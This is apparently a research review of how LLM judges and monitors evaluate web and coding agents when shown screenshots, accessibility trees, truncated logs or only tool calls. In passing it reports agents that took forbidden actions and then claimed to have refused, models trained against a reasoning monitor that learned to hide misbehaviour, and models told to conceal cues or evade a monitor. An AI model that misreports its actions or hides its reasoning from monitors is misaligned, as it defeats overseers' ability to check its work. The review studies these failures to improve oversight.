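The agreement percentages look better than they are because the agents usually failed. People passed an average of 22% of the five agents' runs on one set of tasks and 30% on another, where the agents also had written instructions for the site. A baseline judge that always answered "failure" would agree with people on 70% to 78% of runs. AgentTrek's judge falls below that range, and the final-screenshot and all-screenshots judges fall within it. People passed only 9% to 17% of SeeAct's runs, so the baseline would agree with them on at least 83%, while WebJudge agreed on 80.9%. NavEval is the only judge in the table that is far above the baseline on average.

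The older results have the same problem. In Online-Mind2Web, AgentTrek's judge agreed with people on 64.3% of Agent-E's runs, while a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed on 72%. Balanced accuracy would show the difference between these views more clearly, but neither study reports it for them.

NavEval's 15.3-point lead over Autonomous Evaluation with the same judge model suggests that structured text can replace most of the screenshots. A request to a shop's search service can contain the exact price range and dates that the agent set, whereas the page may show them in small type or not at all. But the prompts also differed, and the group that designed NavEval ran the test. Dong and colleagues also report 97.0% agreement for NavEval on runs from Online-Mind2Web, compared with 81.9% to 87.2% for most earlier methods on the same three agents. That gap overstates the value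 of what NavEval shows the judge, because the earlier results used older judge models. On the WebRetriever runs, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised WebJudge's agreement by nearly 10 points with no change to its method.

### The final page as a picture or as text

A judge can see a web page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page's buttons, links and headings. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared these two formats, along with two earlier judge designs, on 1,302 runs by four agents. Six experts labelled the runs from the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website when those weren't enough.

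Precision here is the share of runs the judge passed that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that it passed. Low precision means that many of the runs the judge passed had failed.

| View | Judge model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, actions and final screenshot | GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% | 69.5% |
| Thoughts, actions and a caption of the final page | GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
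| Summaries of how each page changed | Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |
| Simplified judge, final accessibility tree | Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Simplified judge, final accessibility tree | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| Simplified judge, final screenshot | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 80.3% | 73.7% |

The new, simplified judge is in the last three rows. It also works from the agent's reasoning and answers three questions at once: whether the run succeeded, whether it had side effects, and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself.

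With Llama 3.3 as judge, precision was 15 points lower with summaries of every change than with the final accessibility tree. The summaries cover the whole run, but the judge has to infer the final state from them. Part of the difference may come from the form of the verdict, since the summary-based judge rated runs from 1 to 5 and passed those scoring at least 4. Small gaps between the other views mean little, because a change of design could shift recall by about 9 points even when the final page was in the same form. GPT-4o's recall with a final screenshot was 71.5% in the older design and 80.3% in the simplified one.

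The cleanest comparison uses one judge, GPT-4o mini, and changes only how the final page is presented to it. The fourth column of the table below, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of failed runs the judge passes for every 100 successful runs in the set.

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall | Failed runs passed per 100 successes | F1 on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
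| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% | 48 | 67.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 54 | 58.3% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 43 | 30.8% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 50 | 28.4% |

Adding the screenshot made the judge pass more successful runs and fewer failed ones, while adding the accessibility tree made it pass more of both. Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information distracted the judge, because the tree and screenshot together gave lower precision than the screenshot alone. But the F1 scores for the three views that include the page are within about one point of each other, so the choice among them mainly affects which errors the judge makes.

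Without the final page, the judge was least accurate about success but best at detecting that an agent was repeating itself. Its recall on repetition fell from 59.1% to 18.5% when it also saw the final screenshot. Repetition shows up in the sequence of actions, and the final page seems to have drawn the judge's attention away from that sequence. The judge was not useful for detecting side effects, whichever view of the run it was given, because about 93% of its flags were wrong.

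The experts' labels don't show which errors each view hid, but Lù and colleagues examined a GPT-4o judge's failures and found several caused by trusting the agent's reasoning. In one, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, repeated the claim. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed the run. Removing the reasoning would have removed these false claims, but the judge would still have needed to see the page to notice the failures.

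Other errors were unrelated to what the judge was shown. An agent asked to buy a box of cereal found the right one but stopped without paying, and the judge stated that the agent had bought it.

Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on these runs with the same version of GPT-4o and got a precision of 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the accessibility-tree judge. This modestly supports keeping selected intermediate screenshots. With o4-mini, precision rose to 82.0%, but recall was relatively low because that judge was stricter.

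AgentRewardBench also found that the benchmarks' own automatic checks passed only 55.9% of the web runs that experts considered successful, partly because some checks demand an exact string and reject a full sentence containing the right answer. A study that used those checks to evaluate judges on shortened transcripts would count many correct verdicts as errors, so human labels are worth collecting. Human labels also vary. When another annotator relabelled one set of runs, the new labels matched the originals on 89.3% of them. If judges already agree with human labels at close to that rate, small differences between the judges may only reflect noise in the labels.

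### Page addresses and action histories

Most of the judges above receive the list of actions by default. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how this list affects the verdict. Its 120 tasks ask agents to search travel and booking sites under several constraints, such as a city, two dates and a number of guests. GPT-4o judges each constraint separately, and a run succeeds only if it satisfies all of them. The table shows the success rates the judge gave three agents as it received more information.

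| Agent | Final screenshot | Page address added | Action history added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | 12.6% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 25.0% | 29.9% | 30.0% |

The URL of a results page often contains the location and dates, so it can confirm a constraint that the screenshot doesn't show. In one run, a security check blocked the agent, but the URL still contained the car rental, city and dates the agent had requested.

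Logeswaran and colleagues found that verdicts made with the history were more generous and correlated less with human evaluation, although they don't give the correlations. If the history contained an action that typed "New York" into a field, the judge often assumed that the field now held "New York", whether or not the page had accepted the text.

Adding the address also raised success rates, and for two of the three agents it raised them by more than adding the history did, so success rates alone can't show that the address helped. The case for addresses rests on the example and on reasoning about what they contain. NavEval's high agreement with people is better evidence for using them, though NavEval added network requests at the same time. Counting a blocked search as progress is also a problem when the question is whether the user got a result.

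Adding the action history raised Claude Computer Use's score by 5 points and the other two agents' scores by less than one, so Claude Computer Use's gap behind Llama shrank from 5.7 points to 1.5. A team that adds or drops the history between two evaluations could therefore mistake a change in what the judge sees for a change in the agents. With 120 tasks, though, 5 points is only about six runs.

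These results seem to contradict those from WebJudge and NavEval, which both show the judge the agent's actions and agree well with human verdicts. The difference is probably that those judges also see evidence of what the actions did, in screenshots from the middle of the run or in the requests the browser sent. Logeswaran and colleagues showed the judge only the final page, so it had nothing to check an early action against once the page had changed.

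The evaluation on WebVoyager's own tasks kept that benchmark's usual protocol, which gives the judge the last 15 screenshots and any final reply. The original agent stopped after 15 steps, so this limit covered its whole run. For an agent whose runs exceed 100 screenshots, the same limit drops more than 85 of them and keeps only the end of the run.

### Writing down the evidence before judging

A judge can also read the whole run in stages and work from notes. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check whether an agent's answer is based on anything it saw. Each of its 220 tasks on English and Korean websites comes with a list of facts the agent must observe, such as a product's dimensions and price.

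The judge works in three steps. It first records the visible text and relevant visual cues, such as icons or badges, from the screenshots. It then matches the claims in the agent's answer and the required facts to items in that record. Finally, it decides whether those items support each claim and required fact. The last two steps use only the record, not the screenshots.

Nam and colleagues compared this procedure with judging directly from the images, using the same judge model and runs. The table shows agreement with human labels by run length.

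| Input to the judge | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence as text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, downsampled | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Windows of eight images, with text recognised from the screens | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Windows of eight images | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The gap between extracted evidence and the best image input is 17 to 33 points. The changes along each row are less meaningful because the human labels cover only 126 runs. If the length groups are equal, each has 42 runs, and the rise from 89% to 97% is three or four runs. When the judge was given all the screenshots, its agreement with the human verdicts didn't fall steadily with length. Judging from images was poor even for the shortest runs, which suggests that reading details from many pictures is as much of a problem as total length.

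The 58% looks worse than it is because the labels are finer than pass or fail. Across all 126 runs, the judge agreed with people on 91.3% and had a kappa of 0.864, which implies a chance agreement of about 36%. If the labels were only pass or fail, two raters who agreed that often would have a chance agreement of roughly 50% or more. The labels are probably the four that Nam and colleagues define: a failed task, an answer without the required evidence, an answer that goes beyond the evidence, and a fully supported answer.

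Truncation drops content based on its position or length, before any model has read it. With extraction, a model reads everything and keeps what seems relevant, so a price that appears at step 6 of 50 can survive. The extracted text can also be easier for the judge to use than the screenshots were. But extraction takes more compute than truncation, because a model has to process every screenshot.

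A detail that the extractor leaves out is as lost as one that truncation removes. In one run, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the extracted record didn't describe the visual details, so the later steps could not verify the claim. Most disagreements with people came from tasks that depend on such visual cues. In another disagreement, a human annotator and a GPT judge accepted an answer supported by search results, while the Qwen and Gemini judges required the city's own alerts page. Changing what the judges see would not settle that disagreement.

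The study also shows how much a judge can miss if it considers only whether the answer looks right. Google's Gemini agent gave a satisfactory answer on 83.2% of the tasks. On 12.7% of all tasks, the answer looked satisfactory but the agent had never observed the required evidence. On another 21.8%, the agent had observed the evidence, but its answer claimed more than the evidence showed. Together these make up 41% of the apparent successes. Three annotators reviewed 27 runs in which the judge had found the required evidence missing, and all three agreed in 25.

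An unsupported answer may still be correct, so these runs are not errors in the usual sense. A judge that reads only the request and the answer may be right or wrong to pass them, depending on what the team wants to measure.

### Letting the judge choose what to read

In AgentHorizon, a benchmark of recorded desktop tasks, Lù and colleagues gave models either a fixed input or tools to open the log and choose which screenshots to inspect. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions, for example with one requirement changed, and recorded themselves carrying out each. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other.

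With this design, a judge needs to see the instruction, which a tail-only cut can remove. Of the 850 recordings, 523 appear with both instructions. Without the instruction, the two items built from each of these recordings are identical, so any judge will get one of the two right on average. The other 327 recordings appear only as failures, because reviewers had unresolved doubts about whether they met their own instruction. By the formula based on total variation distance, a judge that could recognise all 327 from the recording alone would reach a balanced accuracy of at most 69%. A judge that couldn't recognise them would stay at 50%.

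The table shows results for models that judged the harder of the benchmark's two test sets both ways. That set contains 528 items that three other models often got wrong.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, fixed input | Balanced accuracy, selective reading | Successes accepted, fixed → selective | Mismatches rejected, fixed → selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 56.4% → 71.8% | 80.7% → 90.0% |
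| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 70.0% → 65.6% | 84.7% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 85.9% → 67.4% | 47.2% → 71.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 93.8% → 75.3% | 61.5% → 65.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 95.2% → 77.1% | 43.9% → 52.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 63.0% → 61.7% | 57.1% → 31.9% |

Selective reading gave GPT-5.5 the best score of any judge in the study and helped it on both successes and mismatches. Most of the other judges made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. Of the eight models tested with and without tools for selective reading, six rejected more mismatches with the tools, and six accepted fewer successes. The two Qwen models lost more on successes than they gained on mismatches. A judge that opens only some screenshots may miss the one that confirms a requirement and conclude that the run never met it, much as GPT-4V did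 when it saw only the last page of a WebVoyager run.

The comparison varied more than the view. The tool-using judges ran in different software for each provider, and that software controls how the model selects images and manages its context. With fixed inputs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Qwen models received screenshots merged four to an image, while GPT-5.5 did not, and all three scored higher than GPT-5.5. Part of GPT-5.5's gain may therefore come from starting with a poor fixed input.

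AgentHorizon also labels why each mismatch fails, which most studies with human verdicts don't do. A critical mistake misses the main goal, a misunderstanding follows a plausible but wrong reading of the instruction, and a bad side effect achieves the goal but causes harm or an unwanted result. The harder set has 48 critical mistakes, 142 misunderstandings and 107 bad side effects. Labels like these would let a tester measure how many more errors of each type a judge misses when a transcript is cut. In one 195-step recording, the person carried out the request but also published changelog content that the instruction hadn't asked for, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the run a success.

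## Keeping only the beginning, the end or a recent window of a text log

The main argument for keeping only part of a text log is that judges tend to do worse on long ones. *Aligning Agents via Planning* tested whether reward models and language-model judges could pick the better run in 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than random guessing. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find the cause of failures in three sets of logs with median lengths between 39,000 and 286,000 tokens. They split each set into thirds by log size, and scores fell as the logs grew in all three.

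The drop above 32,000 tokens is based on few examples. The longest single run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, so only judges that read both runs together could exceed 32,000. Even in the category with the longest runs, an average pair has about 13,000 tokens. Accuracy also didn't collapse as the number of turns increased. Language-model judges were right on 60.2% of pairs with five or fewer turns and 65.8% of pairs with more than 30, though reward models that score each run separately fell from 56.8% to 52.0%.

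Raj and colleagues have stronger evidence that length matters, but they responded by having the judge read more of the log. Their judge opens the log with tools instead of receiving it in the prompt. After its first diagnosis, they told it three times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet examined. On the 50 failures with the longest logs, Opus 4.8's F1 rose from 0.471 to 0.608, and the share of records it had opened rose from 70.5% to 98.5%. Telling it only to reconsider gave an F1 of 0.479. In one case, the judge first blamed the agent for giving up after a short wait, then opened a console log it had skipped and found that the agent had waited the full simulated period and the environment had sent nothing.

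Judges therefore seem to do worse on long logs partly because they never reach some of the evidence, and a fixed cut would permanently remove some of that evidence. The result isn't uniform, however. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 under either instruction, and further searching didn't help Opus 4.8 on the largest third of logs in two of the sets. On a benchmark with a median log of only 2,400 tokens, the extra turns lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437. Each size group contains 11 to about 50 logs, and longer logs may also come from harder tasks.

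### What a head-only cut removes

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often enforces the length limit too. If it truncates from the right, it keeps only the beginning of the log, even if nobody chose that.

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal states to tell which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. The two texts in each pair share the whole conversation and differ only in the last reply. Kirin found that an earlier version of the study, which kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, had left 649 of 8,000 pairs identical. In 615 of these, the replies first differed after the limit, and the other 34 pairs were identical before truncation.

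An identical pair gave the classifier a score of exactly zero, which the scoring rule counted as an error. The measured accuracy depends on how those pairs count:

| Text kept | Treatment of identical pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 384 tokens | Counted as errors | 56.5% |
| First 384 tokens | Left out | 61.5% |
| First 384 tokens | Counted as half right | 60.6% |
| Last 384 tokens | Counted as half right | 60.6% |

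About four points of the apparent loss came from counting ties as wrong, although a reader who guesses between two identical texts is right half the time. With ties counted as half right, keeping the end of each text did not improve the overall score. The cut removed information, but this classifier was too weak for the loss to show. If a cut makes a share h of pairs identical and the reader is right on a share a of the others, the expected loss is h(a − 0.5). Here that is 0.077 × 0.115, or 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. A judge that was right on 90% of the pairs that still differed would lose 3.1 points.

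Fewer pairs were identical after right truncation when the token limit was higher. In Kirin's separate test set of 8,552 pairs, the number fell from 125 at 768 tokens to 68 at 1,024.

Much of what distinguishes a successful agent run from a failed one comes late in the log. Two attempts at the same task begin with the same instructions and tool definitions. The last edit, the final test run and the reply to the user are at the end, so keeping only the beginning removes them first. The remaining text may include a sensible plan and a good start, but it doesn't show whether the agent finished.

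Kirin recommends counting how many inputs become identical after truncation. This works when logs with planted faults are paired with the clean logs they were made from. It would miss most of the damage truncation does in ordinary runs, because their shortened logs usually differ in wording even when the cut has removed every sign of the outcome. For those runs, a team could count how many logs lose their final reply or last tool output.

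Keeping only the end worked for Kirin's pairs because the dropped part was the same in both texts, but a judge may need the earlier part of an agent's log. For example, GPT-4V rejected many successful web runs when it was given only the last screenshot.

### A window of recent steps

A judge that monitors a run as it happens can read the latest steps and skip the older ones. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested how many earlier steps such a judge needs. Its test set has 639 coding-agent runs in which the agent does something harmful and 639 clean counterparts, all written by language models. The judge checks one step at a time, and a run counts as flagged once the judge flags any step.

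The table shows the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged, and the share of those flagged runs in which the first flag was timely, meaning it came at the faulty step or up to three steps later. The last column is the product of the two shares.

| Steps given to the judge | Faulty runs flagged | Flags that were timely | Faulty runs flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 58% | 52% | 30% |
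| Current and 3 preceding | 60% | 56% | 34% |
| Current and 5 preceding | 62% | 59% | 37% |
| Current and all preceding | 60% | 55% | 33% |

Felicia and colleagues conclude that five preceding steps is the best setting, arguing that older steps dilute the relevant text. The evidence for this is weak. Recall differs by two points, or about 13 runs, between five preceding steps and all of them. They give no confidence intervals for these figures, but with 639 runs, sampling error alone is about four points either way on each recall figure. Scores also varied between repeated runs of the judge, with a standard deviation of up to two points. The rise in timely flags from 30% to 37% is better evidence that a judge benefits from seeing a few earlier steps.

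The runs are also too short to test a window properly. Felicia and colleagues chose lengths evenly between 3 and 20 steps and placed the fault evenly between the second step and the second-to-last, so the fault comes no later than step 6 in about 61% of faulty runs. When the judge reaches the fault in those runs, the current step and the five before it are the whole run so far, so the text is exactly the same in both settings. The settings would differ much more in a 100-step run.

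The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate for each window, so the small differences in recall could reflect how readily the judge flags any run. The 58% recall from single steps does suggest that the judge can recognise many of these faults from one action, such as sending credentials to an outside server. It would probably need to see more steps to recognise a fault like the one in the 40-step example, where the agent ignores a test failure over many steps.

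### When the decisive text lies outside the window

In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) measured what happens when a model's window excludes the text it needs. They studied Laya, a small public model that answers a multiple-choice question about a text in a single pass, without generating any words. By default it reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and the options, and drops the end of anything longer.

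Khan and T placed each of 177 short passages with known answers at various positions in 1,800-token documents of unrelated text. They tested windows from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The table compares requests where the passage lay entirely outside the window with requests where it lay entirely inside. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

| Version of the model | Correct, passage outside | Correct, passage inside | Mean confidence, outside | Mean confidence, inside |
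|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 26.4% | 38.5% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned on short texts | 27.2% | 40.8% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned on long texts | 27.2% | 68.4% | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Without the passage, the released model was right on 26.4% of requests, compared with 27.0% for uniform guessing and 35.6% for always choosing the most common answer to each question. Training on long texts raised accuracy by 27.6 percentage points over training on short ones when the passage was inside the window but, as expected, by only 0.1 points when it was outside.

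The model's confidence gives almost no warning that the relevant passage is missing from the window. The released model's confidence separated requests with the passage from requests without it no better than chance. The version trained on long texts was the most confident, so it could mislead users the most. If a team accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, that version would pass 59% of the requests that lack the passage, and 65% of those accepted answers would be wrong. When the passage is inside the window, only 18% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

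Laya's software also flags every text it shortens, so it flagged every request whose passage lay outside the window. But only 33.3% of the flagged requests had lost the passage. In nearly all the others, the software had cut only unrelated text. The 33.3% figure depends on where Khan and T placed the passages and which window sizes they tested, so it doesn't predict the share for other texts.

The precision of such a flag on agent logs would depend on the share of the log that remains. If a judge reads 32,000 tokens of a 100,000-token log and the decisive text is equally likely to be anywhere, the cut removes it 68% of the time. If the verdict needs two pieces of evidence from independent positions, at least one is missing about 90% of the time. Two pieces in neighbouring steps would both be kept more often. A flagged log is therefore worth rereading in another way, but the flag is a poor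 reason to discard the verdict.

Claude Opus 5 mostly noticed when a software bug blanked out an agent's tool calls, so current language-model judges might notice some gaps that Laya doesn't. But blank steps are visible in a log, while a log that stops at step 12 can look like a run that ended there.

A head-only cut can also make a judge rely on evidence that later text overturns. Khan and T placed two passages with conflicting answers in one document, 900 tokens apart. On questions about sentiment, the released model followed the later passage in 28% of 80 pairs when it could read both, and in 9% when the window excluded the later one. In an agent's log, the later passage might record the repair of an early mistake, which a head-only judge would miss.

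### Head, tail and both ends on the same texts

A fair comparison of positional cuts has to use the same texts and the same model. Khan and T did this with 1,120 of their synthetic documents, each 1,000 or 1,800 tokens long, placing the passage at one of seven positions from start to end. The first five methods fit the text into a 512-token window. The scan reads the document in overlapping 312-token pieces and takes the answer from the piece with the highest confidence.

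| What the model reads | Released model | Fine-tuned on short texts |
|---|---|---|
| Start only | 28% | 33% |
| End only | 32% | 33% |
| A quarter from the start, the rest from the end | 33% | 39% |
| Half from each end | 34% | 39% |
| Sentences that share words with the question | 32% | 41% |
| Scan of the whole document | 40% | 46% |
| Whole document in a 2,048-token window | 33% | 39% |

Keeping both ends beat keeping only the start by about five points for both models. It also matched reading the whole document, more likely because these models read long texts badly than because the middle isn't needed. The released model was right 60.5% of the time when the passage opened the document, but 38.4% when just 100 tokens of unrelated text came before it, even with a window large enough for everything. Text after the passage did little harm. Cutting text can help such models by removing distractions,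 but it also loses some passages, and here the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The start-only cut did well only when the passage was at the very start, and the end-only cut only when it was at the very end. Keeping both ends worked in both cases, but not when the passage was in the middle. The averages in the table therefore reflect passages spread evenly through the text, and the evidence in an agent's logs may not be spread that way.

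The scan's advantage is also hard to carry over to judging agents. Laya chooses among fixed answers, whereas a judge looking for faults could raise a false alarm on every piece it reads. With 11 pieces, a 5% false-alarm rate per piece would flag about 43% of clean runs if the errors were independent and one flag failed the run. A scan also can't connect a rule in one piece with the action that breaks it in another.

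Khan and T didn't run the model trained on long texts in this comparison. Of the three models, that one is the closest to a capable long-context judge, since it kept most of its accuracy when other text came before the passage. The ranking therefore comes from two models that answered at most 46% of the questions correctly. That's too weak a basis for choosing whether to keep the beginning or the end of a real log, where the judge is far stronger, the steps are connected, and a verdict may depend on several of them.

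## Judging from actions alone

An actions-only view keeps the tool call from every step, whereas cutting by position removes some steps entirely. The strictest actions-only view omits the reasoning, the tool outputs and even the agent's final reply.

### The case for showing only calls

An agent's tool calls are usually short, so a judge can read them all at once and know that no step is missing. Keeping only the calls shortens the transcript less when the agent writes long files, because the calls contain the files.

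Calls also record what the agent did, which can differ from what it said it did. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) collects published transcripts in which a model reasons that it has to escalate a problem and then carries on with the task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks where the agent should refuse or ask a question. In 115 runs, or 2.6%, the agent took an action it should have withheld and then claimed it had not. A GPT-5.4 judge that read only the reply counted all 115 as proper refusals. A fixed rule that checked for forbidden calls caught 98 of them. The other 17 were requests for information, for which the benchmark scores only the reply.

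An actions-only view also leaves out most of what the agent says about its own success. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changes to an agent's stated reasoning can change a judge's verdict. It also cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, in which models could hide misbehaviour after training against a monitor that read their reasoning. Reasoning can also make a monitor too strict. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested six models and found that monitors frequently flagged harmless reasoning. Dropping the reasoning doesn't remove every claim the agent makes, though, because commit messages and emails are part of its tool calls.

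*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to judge agents by their observable behaviour. A transcript shows what information the agent had and what it did, but can't establish what the model relied on internally. The paper's automatic evaluator therefore ignores the agent's reasoning but reads the tool results.

### Which errors remain visible

In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent must refund a duplicate charge, C2, and then notify the customer. Before it pays, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund, and how much to refund.

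Some errors are visible in the calls alone. The agent may run a command the task forbids, refund a charge the user didn't mention, or never send a required notification. It may also look up one charge and then refund another. Lin and colleagues count that refund as unsupported even if the two charges have the same amount, and a judge can see from the calls that the agent never looked up the charge it refunded.

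Suppose the agent looks up C2, refunds it and sends the customer a notice with the refund number R42. These calls are correct if the lookup showed an eligible duplicate and the refund tool returned R42. They are wrong if the lookup showed that C2 was ineligible, if the refund tool returned an error that the agent ignored, or if R42 belongs to another refund. The calls are the same in every case. A judge that also reads the reply can see the agent's claim that the refund went through but can't check it.

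Errors of this kind may be common. Lin and colleagues tested ten pairings of model and harness on 131 cases that call for a single action, and success rates ranged from 31.3% to 61.1%. Agents usually carried out the action correctly once they had the evidence they needed. Failures often began earlier, when agents stopped investigating too soon or acted before they had established the required facts. A judge that reads only the calls can notice that a lookup is missing, but it can't tell whether a lookup returned what the agent needed.

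### Warnings that appear only in a tool result

AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should act on one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The reason to stop is in the request or the list of available tools in 166 pairs, and it appears only in what a tool returns in the other 97.

| Category | Pairs | Reason to stop |
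|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 34 | A tool that the task can't do without keeps returning errors |
| Conflicting evidence | 30 | A result contradicts the request or another result |
| Emergent risk | 33 | A result carries a warning, such as a "do not delete" tag on a file |

In these three categories, the request is the same in both versions. An agent that makes the same calls in both is right in one and wrong in the other, but an actions-only judge receives identical input, so its expected paired discrimination on such runs is zero. Some pairs of runs will differ, because an agent may retry a failing tool or make extra checks when results conflict.

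Of the 97 pairs, 50 involve requests for information rather than for a change to the environment. The error in those pairs is in the agent's reply, which a strict actions-only view omits. In the other 47, the tool calls show whether the agent made the change but not whether it should have.

The calls also don't show why an agent went ahead. Liu and colleagues found that a tool had already returned the warning in 74% of the failures in these three categories, while the agent had not seen it in the other 26%. If an agent lists the files in a folder and then deletes them, the calls don't show whether the list contained a "do not delete" tag. The agent may have ignored the warning, or it may not have looked far enough to find it. Developers would need to fix these two failures differently.

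A judge that always answered "ignored the warning" would be right on 74% of these failures without reading the log. A study that tests whether judges can diagnose such failures from calls should therefore compare the judges' accuracy with that figure.

Agents did worst on conflicting evidence. On average, the 17 models handled both versions correctly in only 28% of those pairs, mostly because they went ahead when they should have stopped. Showing a judge only the actions therefore hides the evidence of a mistake that current agents often make.

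The rule that caught 98 false refusals worked without tool outputs because the benchmark specifies which actions the agent must withhold in each task. A judge of ordinary runs has no such list, so it would have to work out from the tool results that the agent should have stopped.

### What "action-only" means in different studies

Studies that compare monitors often give one monitor only the agent's actions, another only its reasoning, and a third everything. The results are hard to apply to agent transcripts because "action" can mean the final response, a tool call, or a tool call with its result.

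*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) compares all three monitors on looped models, which apply the same layers several times to each token. The eight tasks involve no tools, so "action" can only mean the final response. The paper defines the action-only monitor as one that sees "both CoT and action" (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning), but this is probably a mistake, because that monitor scored far below the one that saw only the reasoning. For an agent transcript, the closest equivalent to the action-only monitor is an outcome-only view.

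Each question came with a cue, and the monitor had to decide whether the model had used it. In five tasks the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three it was an extra condition that the model should take into account.

The score covers only the successful runs that had the cue. It is the share of them that the monitor flagged, divided by the smallest share that the cue must have caused, and capped at 100%. Suppose a model succeeds in one of four runs without the cue and in all four with it. The cue then caused at least three quarters of the successes, so a monitor that flags two of the four runs scores 0.5/0.75, or 67%.

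The table gives scores for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the larger of the two models whose loop count the study varied, at its default setting. The second and third rows are averages of the per-task results.

| Tasks and instructions | Final response only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tasks | 35.9% | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| Five tasks where the cue is the answer | 5.7% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
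| Three tasks where the cue is a condition | 86.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| All eight, model told to conceal the cue | 21.6% | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| All eight, model told to evade a monitor | 33.9% | 68.8% | 71.3% |

The overall 36-point gap between the final response and the reasoning combines two very different results. When the cue is the answer, a copied answer looks the same as one the model worked out, so the final response contains almost no evidence. When the cue is a condition, the response often shows that the model took it into account, and the gap is only 13 points.

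These scores also don't penalise false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would score 100%, so the comparison can't show whether the reasoning-only monitor was more accurate or just more likely to flag runs. That matters because monitors of reasoning tend to flag too many runs. The model also has only 2.6 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues left out agent and coding tasks because they were too hard for the open looped models.

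How much a monitor loses without the reasoning also depends on how much of its reasoning the model writes down. When the smaller Ouro model applied its layers eight times instead of four and was told to conceal the cue, the reasoning-only score on logic puzzles fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Dropping such models' reasoning may remove less evidence.

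In a comparison closer to agent judging, *Gaming the Judge* removed the original reasoning from web agents' runs but kept the actions and screenshots. The share of successful runs that judges passed fell by up to 13 points, the drop for o4-mini, and F1 also fell for many of the judges. This is probably because the actions were harder to interpret without the reasoning. For example, one action types a search phrase into a box numbered 1604, which is hard to understand without knowing what the box is for.

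| View | What the judge reads | What it lacks | Loss it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict actions-only | Task and tool calls | Reasoning, tool outputs, reply | Both kinds together |
| "Action-only" in Wang and colleagues | Final response | Reasoning | Dropping reasoning |
| Reasoning removed in *Gaming the Judge* | Actions and screenshots | Reasoning | Dropping reasoning |
| Calls without server responses in Ghafouri's medical tests | Tool calls | Tool outputs | Dropping tool outputs |

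### Two separate losses

None of these studies compares the strict actions-only view with the full log, so the total loss from using that view is unknown. It can't be inferred from results for a judge that lacks only the reasoning, because that judge may still get the evidence from screenshots or tool outputs.

Ghafouri provides the best measurement of the loss from dropping tool outputs. Hiding the server's responses lowered paired discrimination on unchanged answers by about 0.3. Zhu and Pu's view, which included tool names and arguments but no results, is less useful here because it also left out the agent's recorded choice.

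The 13-point drop in *Gaming the Judge* concerns successful runs that the judge wrongly rejected, so it is on a different scale from Ghafouri's figure, which concerns planted errors, many of them dangerous, that the judge could no longer tell from correct runs. Missing those errors is the more serious problem for a team that uses a judge to catch harm, but a team comparing agents' success rates may care just as much about rejected successes.

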